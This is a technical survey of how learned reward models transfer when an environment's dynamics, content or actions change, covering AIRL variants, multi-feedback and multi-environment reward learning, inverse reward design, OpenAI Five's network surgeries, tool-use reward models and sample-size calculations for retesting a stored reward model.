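A state-only reward gives the same score to every action in a state, so it can't penalize an action for its effort or risk. If players dislike jumping because it is tiring to control, not because of where they land, no function of the courier's position can represent that. A state-only reward also can't distinguish a courier who opened the door with the key from one who broke it down, if both end up in the same state. A designer can solve this second problem by adding the door's condition to the state, but has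 to know in advance that it matters.

Restricting the reward to states can also make it harder to imitate the expert in the original environment. In Fu and colleagues' tests without transfer, the score on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, fell from 1839.8 with a state-action reward to 891.9 with a state-only one. The score on the undamaged ant fell less, from 1238.6 to 1089.3. Arnob points out that the best form of AIRL for imitation is not the best one for transfer.

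Fu and colleagues also prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward that gives the right policy under all possible dynamics must depend only on the state. A learned reward that depends on anything else can at best work for some changes in the dynamics.

### Rewards that depend on the policy

Discriminators have another weakness, which appears even if the environment stays the same. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, observe that a discriminator only has to separate the expert from the current policy. Early in training, the policy wanders near the entrance of the dungeon, and the discriminator learns to penalise wandering. By the end, the policy plays almost like the expert, and the discriminator adjusts to small differences between them. Neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they train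 on new data, so the final discriminator may no longer penalise the wandering that a new courier does when it starts training from scratch.

To test this, Luo and colleagues trained Half-Cheetah with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an older method whose discriminator doesn't have AIRL's special form. They saved the discriminator every five iterations. They also trained a separate policy from scratch on the true reward and used each saved discriminator to score this policy's behaviour as it improved. The early discriminators identified poor behaviour, but the late ones gave it higher rewards than good behaviour.

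In theory, AIRL should avoid the problem, because its discriminator explicitly includes the policy π, and f converges to the same function regardless of how the policy changed during training. In practice, f is trained on little except expert-like behaviour near the end of training, and nothing keeps its values accurate for other behaviour.

Luo and colleagues' remedy, DARL, saves a discriminator every five iterations and averages the rewards from all the saved ones. Over 500 iterations, this gives about 100 discriminators. Some learned to recognise the mistakes of a barely trained agent, and others those of an almost competent one.

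DARL also replaces the state-only restriction with a looser one. Two encoders, one for the state and one for the action, compress the discriminator's inputs. A separate network learns to predict the next state from the compressed inputs, while the encoders learn to make those predictions worse. If the compressed inputs don't show that the plank leads to the vault, the discriminator can't reward the plank for leading there. But it can still use other information about the action, such as how much effort it takes.

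Luo and colleagues tested DARL on four simulated robots while gravity varied among 20 values between about half and twice normal. They measured how often the learned and true rewards agreed on whether a policy had improved from one training iteration to the next. DARL's reward agreed with the true reward 91 to 94 percent of the time, compared with 29 to 61 percent for state-only AIRL and 26 to 70 percent for GAIL. Policies trained on DARL's reward did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because each reward was tested on the policies trained with it. A reward that trains a policy badly produces a series of similarly bad policies, which are harder to rank.

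The strength of the compression needs careful tuning. Without compression, DARL learned to run under normal gravity but learned nothing under changed gravity. Too much compression removed information the discriminator needed. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the courier's position helps predict its next position and also shows whether it has reached the vault. Luo and colleagues chose the strength by trying several values, which a developer can do only with some independent measure of success.

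### Several kinds of feedback

A developer can also keep the reward model's form and change its training data. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) fits a single reward to four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, pairwise preferences, ratings and emergency stops. Demonstrations determine the reward along the expert's path but constrain it little elsewhere. Preferences constrain it across more of the environment, ratings identify the goal well, and stops mark what to avoid.

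The method needs a formula for the probability of each kind of label, given a reward. Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. For a rating, the trajectory's total reward plus some noise has to fall between two thresholds on a scale. For a stop, the probability depends on the mistakes so far:

P(stop at step τ) = 1 − exp(−λ × Σ ρ^(τ−t) × Δₜ)

Here Δₜ is how much worse the action at step t was than the best one available, λ is the supervisor's strictness, and ρ determines how quickly old mistakes stop mattering. If λ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.1, an action 2 points worse than the best one has a 63 percent chance of causing an immediate stop. If the supervisor lets it pass and the agent makes no more mistakes, the chance of a stop at the next step is about 10 percent.

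One neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each state and action, and a second estimates the long-run value of each action. Training adjusts both to make all the labels as probable as possible, while keeping the two networks consistent with each other and the rewards close to a standard starting distribution. The formulas determine how much a rating counts relative to a demonstration, but the developer still has to estimate how noisy each kind of label is.

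Baur and colleagues used simulated feedback in three small grid worlds and three standard control tasks. They scaled scores so that random behaviour gets 0 and a good policy trained on the true reward gets 100. In the grid worlds, all four kinds of feedback together scored between 95.3 and 100, while the best single kind scored between 78.3 and 95. Training four separate rewards and averaging them scored between 47.3 and 94.1. A Bayesian method that samples possible rewards took about 155 seconds per reward, compared with about 5 for MAVRL.

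Much of this gain came from having more labels. When Baur and colleagues limited every combination to 64 labels in total, the four kinds together scored 46.3 to 61.9 in the grid worlds, while the best single kind scored 61.6 to 74.5. Demonstrations with ratings still scored much higher than any single kind in two of the three grid worlds, at 99.1 and 88.2. So with a small budget, two complementary kinds may work better than a few labels of all four. Finding the right pair is harder for a real developer, who can't search for the best split of each budget by checking scores under the true reward, as Baur and colleagues did.

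To test transfer, they froze each reward and trained new policies on it after changing the dynamics. In two of the grid worlds, they replaced up to 80 percent of the agent's chosen actions with others. At 80 percent, every policy is completely random because there are five actions, so all methods end at zero. In Acrobot, a swinging double pendulum, they changed the relative lengths of the two links. In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land gently, they increased gravity by up to 20 percent and added wind. Rewards learned from all four kinds of feedback combined lost less performance than most single-kind rewards in the grid worlds and Acrobot, and less than copied behaviour in all the environments. In Lunar Lander, demonstrations alone gave a better reward than the full mixture, both before the change (115.7 against 93.5) and after it.

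The mixture also protects against bad labels, except in the demonstrations. The combined reward kept at least 90 percent of its performance when Baur and colleagues made the preferences, ratings or stops far noisier than the model assumed, but only 38 to 77 percent when they did the same to the demonstrations. A studio that combines feedback should therefore check its recorded playthroughs most carefully, even if it has only a few.

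### Environments that expose different constraints

No combination of feedback types can reveal how people value a feature that never varies. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as the distance to the goal or contact with lava. If people prefer one trajectory to another, the weights must give the preferred one at least as high a total, so every label rules out some possible weights. Suppose every route through a dungeon crosses exactly three squares of ice. Ice then adds the same amount to every total, so no label from that dungeon can reveal what people think of it. More generally, Larian and colleagues prove that if a second environment has trajectories that differ in ways the first one's never do, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the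 first and fails in the second.

The HSCOT algorithm lists every constraint that feedback in the available environments could provide. It then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new constraints, until the chosen environments cover the whole list. Finally, it picks individual labels within those environments the same way.

The experiments used 50 generated grid worlds and 50 generated lava mazes. Environments within each set shared one reward, and 20 percent of each set was kept for testing. The baseline drew as many labels as HSCOT, but at random across the training environments. Averaged over ten repetitions, rewards learned from HSCOT's labels led to no loss in the unseen grid worlds and almost none in the unseen lava mazes, while the baseline's rewards led to some loss throughout.

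The random-selection baseline used more environments than HSCOT. With demonstrations in the grid worlds, random selection drew on an average of 5.2 environments and HSCOT on 4.3. In the lava mazes, the averages were 7.1 and 5.5. Spreading labels over many environments is therefore not enough if the environments and labels are redundant.

HSCOT gives an idea of how few labels could be enough, but a developer can't use it directly because it requires a teacher who already knows the true reward, which is what the developer is trying to learn. It also assumes that the teacher never makes mistakes, and its tests used deterministic dynamics.

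The study's results on feedback types are easier to apply. With five labels, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most, because each one shows the expert rejecting every alternative at every step, while a comparison of two trajectories adds only one constraint. With unlimited labels, comparisons narrow it down further, because they can also rank two bad trajectories, which demonstrations never do. In a small example with two features, comparisons were nearly as informative as demonstrations after 15 to 20 labels. Realistic rewards have many more features, so comparisons would probably need more labels to overtake demonstrations.

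### Choosing where to ask for the next demonstration

A developer who doesn't know the reward can choose environments where the current guess is likely to fail. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) illustrates this with a maze that has three goals. In a fixed maze, the expert always goes to the nearest goal, so even a thousand recordings contain no information about the other two. If the developer moves the walls to make another goal the nearest, one more recording reveals that goal.

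The algorithm from Kleine Buening and colleagues keeps a set of candidate rewards that explain the demonstrations so far. For each available environment, it finds the policy with the smallest average loss across the candidates. The next demonstration comes from the environment where that policy's average loss is largest. For larger problems, they combine this with a version of AIRL that learns one reward from several environments. The weakness is that the algorithm has to train new policies for every available environment before each demonstration, which takes a lot of computation.

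Villin and colleagues choose environments by how informative a demonstration there would be, instead of by expected loss. Their algorithm calculates how strongly the best policy in each environment would respond to a change in each part of the reward. A strong response means that a demonstration in that environment would be informative about that part. The algorithm first takes the environments in turn, then repeatedly requests a demonstration where it would add the most to what earlier ones have determined. Each choice takes little computation because the algorithm reuses policies trained during reward learning.

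They prove that the worst loss across the available environments then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This rate doesn't depend on how many environments there are to choose from, so adding redundant ones does little harm. The table adds active choice to the earlier comparison of losses in the worst of 1,000 new environments, again after 100 demonstrations. The ten training environments differed from each other either by similar amounts or unevenly.

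| How the method used the training environments | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Active choice after an initial rotation | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' method | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Rotation throughout | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| One environment only | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copied behaviour from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

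When the environments differed by similar amounts, rotation was almost as good as active choice. When the differences were uneven, using active choice from the start gave a loss about a third lower than rotation's. In that case, rotation was hardly better than copying the expert in a single environment, because it used most of its demonstrations on environments that revealed much the same things.

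The largest saving in demonstrations came in 100 random mazes with 49 states each. Active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match rotation's result with 100. The version with an initial rotation, which the proof covers, caught up with active choice from the start after about 60. All of these environments are tiny, the rewards are weighted sums of known features, and the method assumes that the expert's degree of randomness is known.

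That last assumption matters in the mazes because the algorithm often chose ones that nobody could solve. The simulated expert moves at random when it can't reach any goal, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally good. A human player would probably search for a hidden door or give up, and the algorithm would wrongly infer a preference from either. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method generally avoids such mazes, because all policies do about equally badly in them. A studio working with human players should remove the unsolvable levels first.

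### More labels in one environment or fewer in several

More labels from one environment only reduce the noise in what that environment can reveal about the reward, so how much a second environment helps depends on which changes the developer expects. Villin and colleagues also tested ten environments that all reveal the same things about the reward. Collecting data in several of them had no advantage, and copying the expert worked about as well as learning a reward. If the next update only changes the color of the walls, new dynamics in the training data won't help either.

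If the dynamics will change, the evidence favours splitting even a modest budget across several environments. When the ten environments in the table differed by similar amounts, using them instead of a single environment cut the loss by more than 80 percent, however the method chose among them. When the differences were uneven, rotation cut the loss by only about a fifth, while active choice from the start cut it by about half. A studio should therefore avoid near-duplicates and choose variants that differ in the ways it expects future patches to change the game, such as swapped routes, slippery floors or a faster guard.

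The main argument against splitting demonstrations across variants is the cost of setting up each variant. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider moving objects or adding obstacles cheap. This is true in a level editor, and especially in a game that generates its levels from seeds, but less so for a physical robot or a live product. Suppose a variant costs as much to prepare as five recordings. With a budget equal to the cost of 100 recordings, preparing ten variants leaves enough for 50 recordings, while preparing three leaves enough for 85. Where switching is expensive, developers can record several demonstrations each time they set up a variant. Villin and colleagues show that this does not weaken their guarantee up to a certain batch size. They also describe a version that picks all the environments in advance, which suits a studio that can only book its players once.

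Human players need time to learn each variant, which the simulations leave out. All of these methods treat the demonstrator as nearly optimal for the current dynamics. If players who know the old dungeon keep stepping onto the plank out of habit after the routes have swapped, their recordings can look as if they like the cellar. The studio should let them practise first and discard the early attempts, even if that leaves fewer recordings per variant.

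## Handling new content and new actions

When only the dynamics change, the courier still encounters squares and objects that the training data covered, although they may now have different consequences. But the training data never constrained the reward model's score for new content. If an update adds mushrooms to the dungeon, no recording or comparison shows one, but the reward model still gives it a score because a neural network produces a number for any input. A mushroom might score highly just because it is the same color as the key.

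### Levels that give the expert away

Many games generate their levels at random, so players rarely see the same layout twice. *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov, 2020) adapts AIRL to such games in a method called DE-AIRL.

AIRL's discriminator has to distinguish the expert's play from the policy's, and random levels let it do so without considering behaviour. Suppose a generator places one to ten objects and one to six enemies, which makes 60 combinations, and the expert records one playthrough in each of three. The policy then practises on random levels, 95 percent of which have a combination that isn't in any recording. In those levels, the discriminator can identify the policy by counting objects and enemies, so the resulting reward is a poor measure of good play. Adding recordings weakens this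 shortcut only slowly, because a real game has far more than 60 combinations.

DE-AIRL removes the shortcut by using a small, fixed set of "seed levels". The expert records one playthrough of each, and the policy trains only on those levels. Counting objects no longer distinguishes the expert from the policy, so the discriminator has to use behaviour. The developer then uses the learned reward to train a new agent in the full game.

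Sestini and colleagues used a state-only reward with AIRL's shaping term and made several changes to stabilise training. They rescaled the rewards to a constant average and spread, and trained the policy for three to five rounds between discriminator updates. They also trained the discriminator on play from earlier policies. They made every episode the same length, because an agent that receives mostly negative rewards can otherwise learn to end the game as fast as possible.

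As in the earlier AIRL tests, the experts were trained on each game's hand-written reward, and the results were scored with it. In MiniGrid, an agent must find a goal by going through two or three connected rooms. With 40 seed levels and 40 demonstrations, new agents trained on the learned reward performed nearly as well as the expert across the full range of levels. With 30 seed levels, the policy did well on those levels, but the reward failed on others. Ordinary AIRL, trained on random levels, failed with 100 demonstrations and needed 1,000 to come close to the expert.

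The other tests used DeepCrawl, a dungeon game built for research. Twenty demonstrations were enough for collecting red potions and for finding a goal in a maze, and ten were enough for attacking an enemy from a distance. Ordinary AIRL did poorly on all three tasks with 100 demonstrations, and on the ranged attack even with 1,000.

The table compares average scores in the full games with those of policies copied from the seed levels using GAIL, the older imitation method.

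| Task | New agent trained on DE-AIRL's reward | Policy copied from as many levels | Policy copied from 100 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid (40 levels) | 12.19 | 9.00 | 9.21 |
| Potions (20 levels) | 3.78 | 1.71 | 2.38 |
| Maze (20 levels) | 141.87 | 33.77 | 66.00 |
| Ranged attack (20 levels) | 2.30 | 1.01 | 1.11 |

The new agents had an advantage because they practised in the full game, while the copied policies were trained only on their seed levels. The comparison is still fair, since further training is a benefit of having a reward, and a copied policy can't improve without one.

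Sestini and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the shaping term, the method performed worse than the full version, even on the seed levels. Rescaling the rewards and giving the discriminator more varied play made training more stable and improved the results on most tasks.

The main practical difficulty is that nobody knows in advance how many seed levels a game needs. Sestini and colleagues could check their choice against the hand-written reward, but a studio that needs a learned reward usually doesn't have a hand-written one. The seed levels also came from the same generator as the test levels, so the results show that a reward can transfer to new arrangements of familiar content, but not that it can score a new kind of object.

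A studio that collects comparisons can take a similar precaution by showing people two clips from the same level. If the clips come from different levels, the reward model may learn to score the scenery.

### Treating a reward as evidence

One way to handle entirely new content is to make the agent cautious. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from a reward that a designer wrote by hand. In its example, the designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map contains only dirt, grass and the target, so the designer doesn't think about lava. On a new map with lava, a robot that takes the reward literally may drive through it.

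Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted on the training map. It assumes that the designer probably chose a reward that produces good behaviour there:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ̃)

Here w̃ is the list of weights that the designer wrote for the terrain types, and w is a candidate for the true weights. φ̃ is how often the robot meets each type, on average, when it follows w̃ on the training map. The product w·φ̃ is therefore the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces, and β measures the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate:

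P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of the candidate before anyone sees the written reward. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

On a map without lava, the robot never meets lava whatever its reward, so the count for lava is always zero. The formula multiplies the true weight for lava by this count wherever the weight appears, so the written reward provides no evidence about the weight. If the robot considered weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely before seeing the written reward, it still considers them equally likely afterward.

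Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 points and each step subtracts 1. A short route takes four steps, one of them through lava, and a detour on dirt takes eight. The detour is worth 2 points. The short route is worth −4, 6 or 16 points, depending on which of three candidate weights for lava is used. Its average is 6, so a robot that maximises the average drives through the lava even though the weight is uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst candidate weight, which makes the short route worth −4, so the robot takes the detour.

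This caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises. If the unfamiliar square contains gold worth 10 points, the robot gives up 14 points by taking the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. Caution is especially unhelpful when a studio wants its courier to test an update, because a courier that avoids every mushroom will never find a bug in one. A few new labels for mushrooms would be more useful.

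Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to one candidate reward function can make it look better or worse than the others. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring rewards relative to the robot's average behaviour on the training map.

In the main experiments, 5 percent of each test map was lava, and the cautious robot entered it less often than the literal one. This was also true when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numerical features for each square. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrain types, which makes it a small learned reward model. In another, a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, and all the methods did worse. The classifier had a good chance of labelling at least one lava square as a target.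 A game developer who maps new objects to the nearest known type before scoring them would create the same problem, because the reward model's input would not show that an object is new.

The method can also handle features that always occurred together in training. In one test, two sensors agreed on all the familiar terrain, but lava, which was new, looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The training map couldn't show which sensor the reward should rely on, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

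### Keeping the true reward among the candidates

Caution protects the robot only if its candidates include a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its red, green and blue values. The true reward is unlikely to be a weighted sum of three color values, so every candidate of that form would probably be wrong.

Rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment can assign different values to options available only in a new one. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) therefore makes it a general requirement for reuse that the set of candidate rewards contain the true reward. A reward that only reproduces the old behaviour isn't enough.

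An adaptation of their flight-booking example shows the difference. Suppose an assistant has only seen Alice choose between a nine-hour flight for $1 and a one-hour flight for $9, and she always takes the shorter one. Any reward that values an hour at more than $1 fits these choices. Then a two-hour flight for $6 becomes available. If Alice values an hour at $9, the one-hour flight is still best, but if she values it at $2, the new flight is better. If her true value is $2, an assistant that stored only the $9-an-hour reward would book the wrong flight, even though that reward fit all her earlier choices.

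A wider set of candidate rewards is more likely to contain the true one, but it gives the agent less guidance. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this trade-off in a small simulated kitchen with two conflicting hand-written rewards. One gave 3 points for cake and none for toast, the other did the reverse, and both gave 1 point for pasta. Their method, MIRD, keeps only rewards that lead to a mixture of the behaviours the two original rewards produce. All its candidates favoured cake or toast, so the agent turned the flour into dough, which both need.

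A variant called MIRD-IF can take each food's value from either source, so one candidate reward function can give 1 point for pasta and nothing for cake or toast. Pasta needs flour instead of dough, so the agent left the flour alone. Waiting is better if both sources are partly wrong, but it wastes time if one of them is right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend MIRD when the agent has to act on the combined rewards, and MIRD-IF when it matters more that the candidates include the true reward function.

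The same condition applies when a developer trains several reward models on the same labels and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. This is useful for new content only if at least one model scores that content about right. If they all score the mushroom as if it were a key, they will agree, and the error won't show up as uncertainty.

### Scoring an action nobody has seen

Suppose an update gives the courier a lockpick. Whether a stored reward model can score its use depends on what the model takes as input.

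| Input | Can it score the lockpick? | Evidence behind the score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| State only | Yes, through the states it leads to | Labels or recordings of similar states | The effort, risk or rudeness of the action itself |
| State and a fixed list of actions | No, until the developer adds an entry | None for the new entry | Everything about the new action |
| State and a description of the action | Yes | Only its resemblance to known actions | Any important difference from those actions |
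| Outcome, such as the next state or a video | Yes, if the input shows the result | Labels or recordings of similar outcomes | Anything that the recorded outcome leaves out |

A state-only reward gives a courier who picked the lock the usual 10 points for reaching the exit. Evidence supports this score because the exit is familiar, but as with the broken door, the score can't reflect any objection to picking the lock.

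A reward model with a fixed list of actions has no input for a new one, such as using a lockpick. A developer can add an input, but the new action's initial score will be arbitrary, chosen by the developer or generated at random. A model that takes descriptions of actions in words can score "use the lockpick" without a new input, but that score may look as reliable as any other even though no training label covers the action.

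Scoring outcomes is usually the best choice when a new action leads to familiar results. *Robometer* (2026) scores videos of a robot's behaviour against a written instruction, and aims to generalise to new tasks and robot bodies. A robot with a different arm needs different motor commands, but a video can still show whether the cup reached the shelf. This advantage disappears if the outcome is also new. For example, a courier who can fly over the walls will reach places that no label covers, whichever of these inputs the reward model uses.

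### What OpenAI carried through the patches

The best-known example of an agent kept in use through game updates is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team strategy game Dota 2 in April 2019. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) report training it for ten months while the game and their own software changed. They used over twenty "surgeries" to transfer the trained policy to new versions of the network or game. The reward was hand-written, so there was no learned reward model to transfer.

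Surgery was meant to let the new policy start with the skill of the old one. When the developers added an input, such as a timer for when certain creatures would appear, they set the weights connecting it to the rest of the network at zero. The policy therefore behaved exactly as before, and further training could increase those weights if the timer was useful. When they doubled the network's memory, they couldn't preserve the policy's behaviour exactly, so they gave the new weights small random values.

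New actions needed more care. The developers at first used a script to control "buyback", which returns a dead hero to the game. When they gave the policy control of buyback all at once, it used the action badly and began to adapt its whole strategy to games full of bad buybacks. They solved this by slowly raising the share of training games in which the policy controlled buyback from 0 to 100 percent. If the policy's skill fell, they went back and tried a slower increase.

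The reward was set at the start of the project and needed only minor adjustments when game versions changed. It mostly scored results, such as 5 points for a win, 0.006 for each unit of gold and −1 for a hero's death. A new item didn't need its own reward term, because it affected the score by helping the team earn gold or destroy buildings.

But some of the weights depended on the details of the game. Landing the killing blow on a minor enemy brings gold and experience worth roughly 0.56 points, so the developers subtracted 0.16 to leave about 0.4. If a patch doubled the gold and experience, the total would rise to about 0.96, giving the agent more than twice the incentive to chase these enemies. A reward based only on winning and losing would need adjusting only if a patch changed what counts as a win. Berner and colleagues trained a smaller agent with this kind of reward, and it learned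 much more slowly but consistently beat a scripted opponent.

Surgery saved a lot of time, though it limited how well the agent finally played. The developers estimate that restarting after each major surgery would have taken 40 months instead of ten, although they would probably have made fewer changes in that case. After the project, they trained a new agent from scratch in the final version of the game. Training took two months and about 20 percent of the original computation, and the new agent won over 98 percent of its games against the old one.

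A developer could use the same technique to add an input for a new action to a learned reward model without changing its old scores, but this would provide no evidence about how to score that action. OpenAI Five learned to use new actions by playing an enormous number of games under a reward that still worked, whereas a learned reward model would need new labels.

### Reward models on unseen tools and tasks

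The most direct recent tests of learned rewards on new actions use language models that call external programs. A tool call is a structured request, and a small mistake can ruin it. In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the only error is a player count of 5 instead of 6. They built a benchmark of 1,500 pairs of correct and incorrect calls. They used it to test reward models trained on preferences between ordinary text responses, and most did not generalise well despite high scores on standard tests.

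Their own reward models read the specifications of the available tools along with the conversation and the proposed call. The researchers replaced function and parameter names in the training data with random strings so that the models generating the incorrect calls couldn't rely on memorised examples. This also means that a reward model can't judge a call by a familiar name and has to use the specification.

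In a test of whether this helped, a language model generated 32 candidate calls for each request and the reward model picked one. On five benchmarks outside the reward model's training data, average accuracy for the smallest language model rose from 39.5 to 64.4 percent. The gains were much smaller for strong language models. On long conversations with several tool calls, selection sometimes lowered accuracy, in one case from 67 to about 62 percent for a model specialised in tool use.

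Another paper called *ToolRM* (2025) criticises the benchmark from Agarwal and colleagues for covering only single-turn requests and for including wrong answers that are too easy to spot. Its replacement benchmark uses longer conversations and mistakes made by seven strong models.

How a reward model is trained can matter as much as its input. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models that judge individual steps, using 984 choices between a correct action and a plausible wrong one. Models built for mathematics or web browsing averaged 49 to 53 percent, about the same as guessing. The researchers then trained a small language model on two sets of tool tasks and tested it on two others. Its accuracy on the unseen sets averaged about 65 percent before training. Supervised training reduced this to 52 percent, or 56 percent when the model also learned to write out its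 reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for choosing the correct action, raised it to 79 percent.

Supervised training on old tools can make a reward model worse at judging new ones, even as it improves on the old ones. Li and colleagues also found that reward models with less than 50 percent accuracy often made an agent perform worse than it did without them. A developer who adds a tool should test the stored reward model on it before using the model to choose actions.

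Transfer to new tasks can work better. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on online shopping, household tasks and simulated science experiments. It learned to predict each environment's final score, so it needed no human preference labels. They then used it to choose the best of five attempts in six unseen environments. Performance improved over a single attempt by the same language model in five of them, including a maze (from 52 to 80 percent) and two sets of tool tasks (from 76.1 to 82.1 and from 41.6 to 43.9). In the sixth, a set of planning games, it fell from 37.7 to 33.3.

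Xia and colleagues also found that training the language model on one task usually made it worse at others, while training a reward model on one task usually helped on others. This supports reusing a reward model rather than a policy, although the loss in the planning games shows that the benefit isn't guaranteed.

A few labels from the new task can make transfer easier. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) trains a model called Precog-RM to predict whether an agent's attempt will succeed. For each new task, the model needs a few labelled attempts, typically four successes and four failures. Without retraining, it converts every attempt into a list of numbers, averages the successes and the failures separately, and checks which average a new attempt is closer to.

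Gill and colleagues measured how often Precog-RM scored a successful attempt higher than a failed one, where guessing would give 50 percent. On unseen tasks from the same benchmarks as the training data, attempted by a language model that was also missing from that data, it did so 79.5 percent of the time after training on attempts by one other model and 83.5 percent after training on attempts by two. On entirely new benchmarks, it did no better than an untrained version of the same network, even with labelled examples from the new task.

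## Testing a stored reward model before reusing it

After an update, a developer has to test a stored reward model before relying on it. The cheapest test needs a few hundred new human labels. Comparing the model with a trusted reward takes more preparation, and training a new policy on the stored model usually costs the most.

### A fresh sample of comparisons

Suppose a preference model matched people's choices in 72.5 percent of comparisons from the old dungeon, and the studio would not reuse it at 65 percent. The studio draws pairs of clips at random from the new version, has people choose between them, and counts how often the model gives the chosen clip the higher score. It accepts a 5 percent chance of rejecting a model that is still at 72.5 percent, and wants a 90 percent chance of rejecting one that has fallen to 65. The number of pairs it needs is

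n = [(1.645 × √(0.725 × 0.275) + 1.282 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.725 − 0.65)]² ≈ 322

The constants 1.645 and 1.282 are the values that a standard normal variable exceeds 5 and 10 percent of the time. The square roots measure how much a single right-or-wrong result varies at each accuracy. With 322 pairs, the studio should reject the model if it gets 220 or fewer (about 68 percent) right. At a dollar per label, the test costs about $320. Smaller drops cost much more to detect. Telling 72.5 percent accuracy from 70 percent would take about 2,800 pairs.

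The calculation assumes the pairs are independent. Ten pairs from one playthrough share a level and a player's habits, so they contain less information than ten pairs from ten playthroughs. If the studio takes ten pairs from each playthrough and results within a playthrough have a correlation of 0.1, it needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many pairs, or about 610.

A random sample can also hide a failure on new content. Suppose a tenth of the new pairs contain mushrooms, and the model only guesses on those. Its overall accuracy is then about 70 percent, and the test with 322 pairs would reject it less than a quarter of the time. The studio can easily detect the guessing by sampling mushroom pairs separately, because about 40 of them are enough to tell 50 percent accuracy from 72.5 percent.

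### How noisy labels lower the accuracy

People don't always choose the better clip, which limits how accurate any model can appear. If the labels are right 80 percent of the time, even a perfect model agrees with only 80 percent of them. A model that identifies the better clip 87.5 percent of the time agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the labelers' mistakes, its measured accuracy is 0.875 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 72.5 percent. If the new labels are right only 70 percent of the time, the same model scores 0.875 × 0.7 + 0.125 × 0.3 = 65 percent, and the studio would probably reject it even though it hasn't become any worse at identifying the better clip.

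Labels can get noisier because annotators are new, instructions are vaguer, or the responses being compared are closer in quality. An update that makes every response good can therefore lower the reward model's measured accuracy.

The studio should therefore have the same people label old and new pairs in the same period, under the same instructions. The model must never have trained on these old pairs, or its accuracy on them will be too high. The studio now needs about 650 pairs from each version to keep the same error rates, because it is comparing two measured accuracies.

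Having two people label some of the pairs also shows how noisy the labels are. Two independent annotators who are each right 80 percent of the time agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of pairs. If each is right 70 percent of the time, they agree on 58 percent. If the annotators' agreement falls along with the model's accuracy, the new pairs may simply be harder to judge.

### What accuracy fails to predict

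A reward model that passes a test can still train a bad policy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models by reversing different shares of the labels in their training data. They treated each one in turn as the true reward, optimised a language model against each of the other nine, and measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved. The rank correlation between accuracy and performance was 0.75 when the reward model only picked the best of several responses, and 0.61 when the language model trained on the scores with PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies.

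How well a reward model's accuracy predicts performance depends on the test pairs. When the reward model picked the best of several responses to maths problems, its accuracy on maths prompts correlated with performance at 0.61, but its accuracy on ordinary chat prompts correlated at only 0.29. For training with PPO, the most informative pairs compared a very good response with a middling one, probably because training moves the policy towards high-scoring responses. For picking among candidates, pairs of middling and poor responses were more informative. A studio that plans to train a new courier should therefore include plenty of comparisons between good and very good play.

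A stored reward model's usefulness also depends on which family of language models the policy comes from. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models, mostly on prompts where the model had to pick the one correct response out of four. The scores predicted well how useful a reward model was for choosing among candidate responses, but when it was used to train a policy from a different model family, performance could drop significantly. A developer who replaces the language model behind a chat product therefore can't rely on the stored reward model's accuracy alone, even if the prompts and users are the same.

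### Distances between reward functions

A developer who has a reward known to be correct can compare the stored model with it without training a policy. Researchers have designed distances for this that first remove differences that don't change the best policy. Simply subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work, because potential shaping can change every score while leaving the best policy the same.

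Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first of these, EPIC. It begins by converting each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

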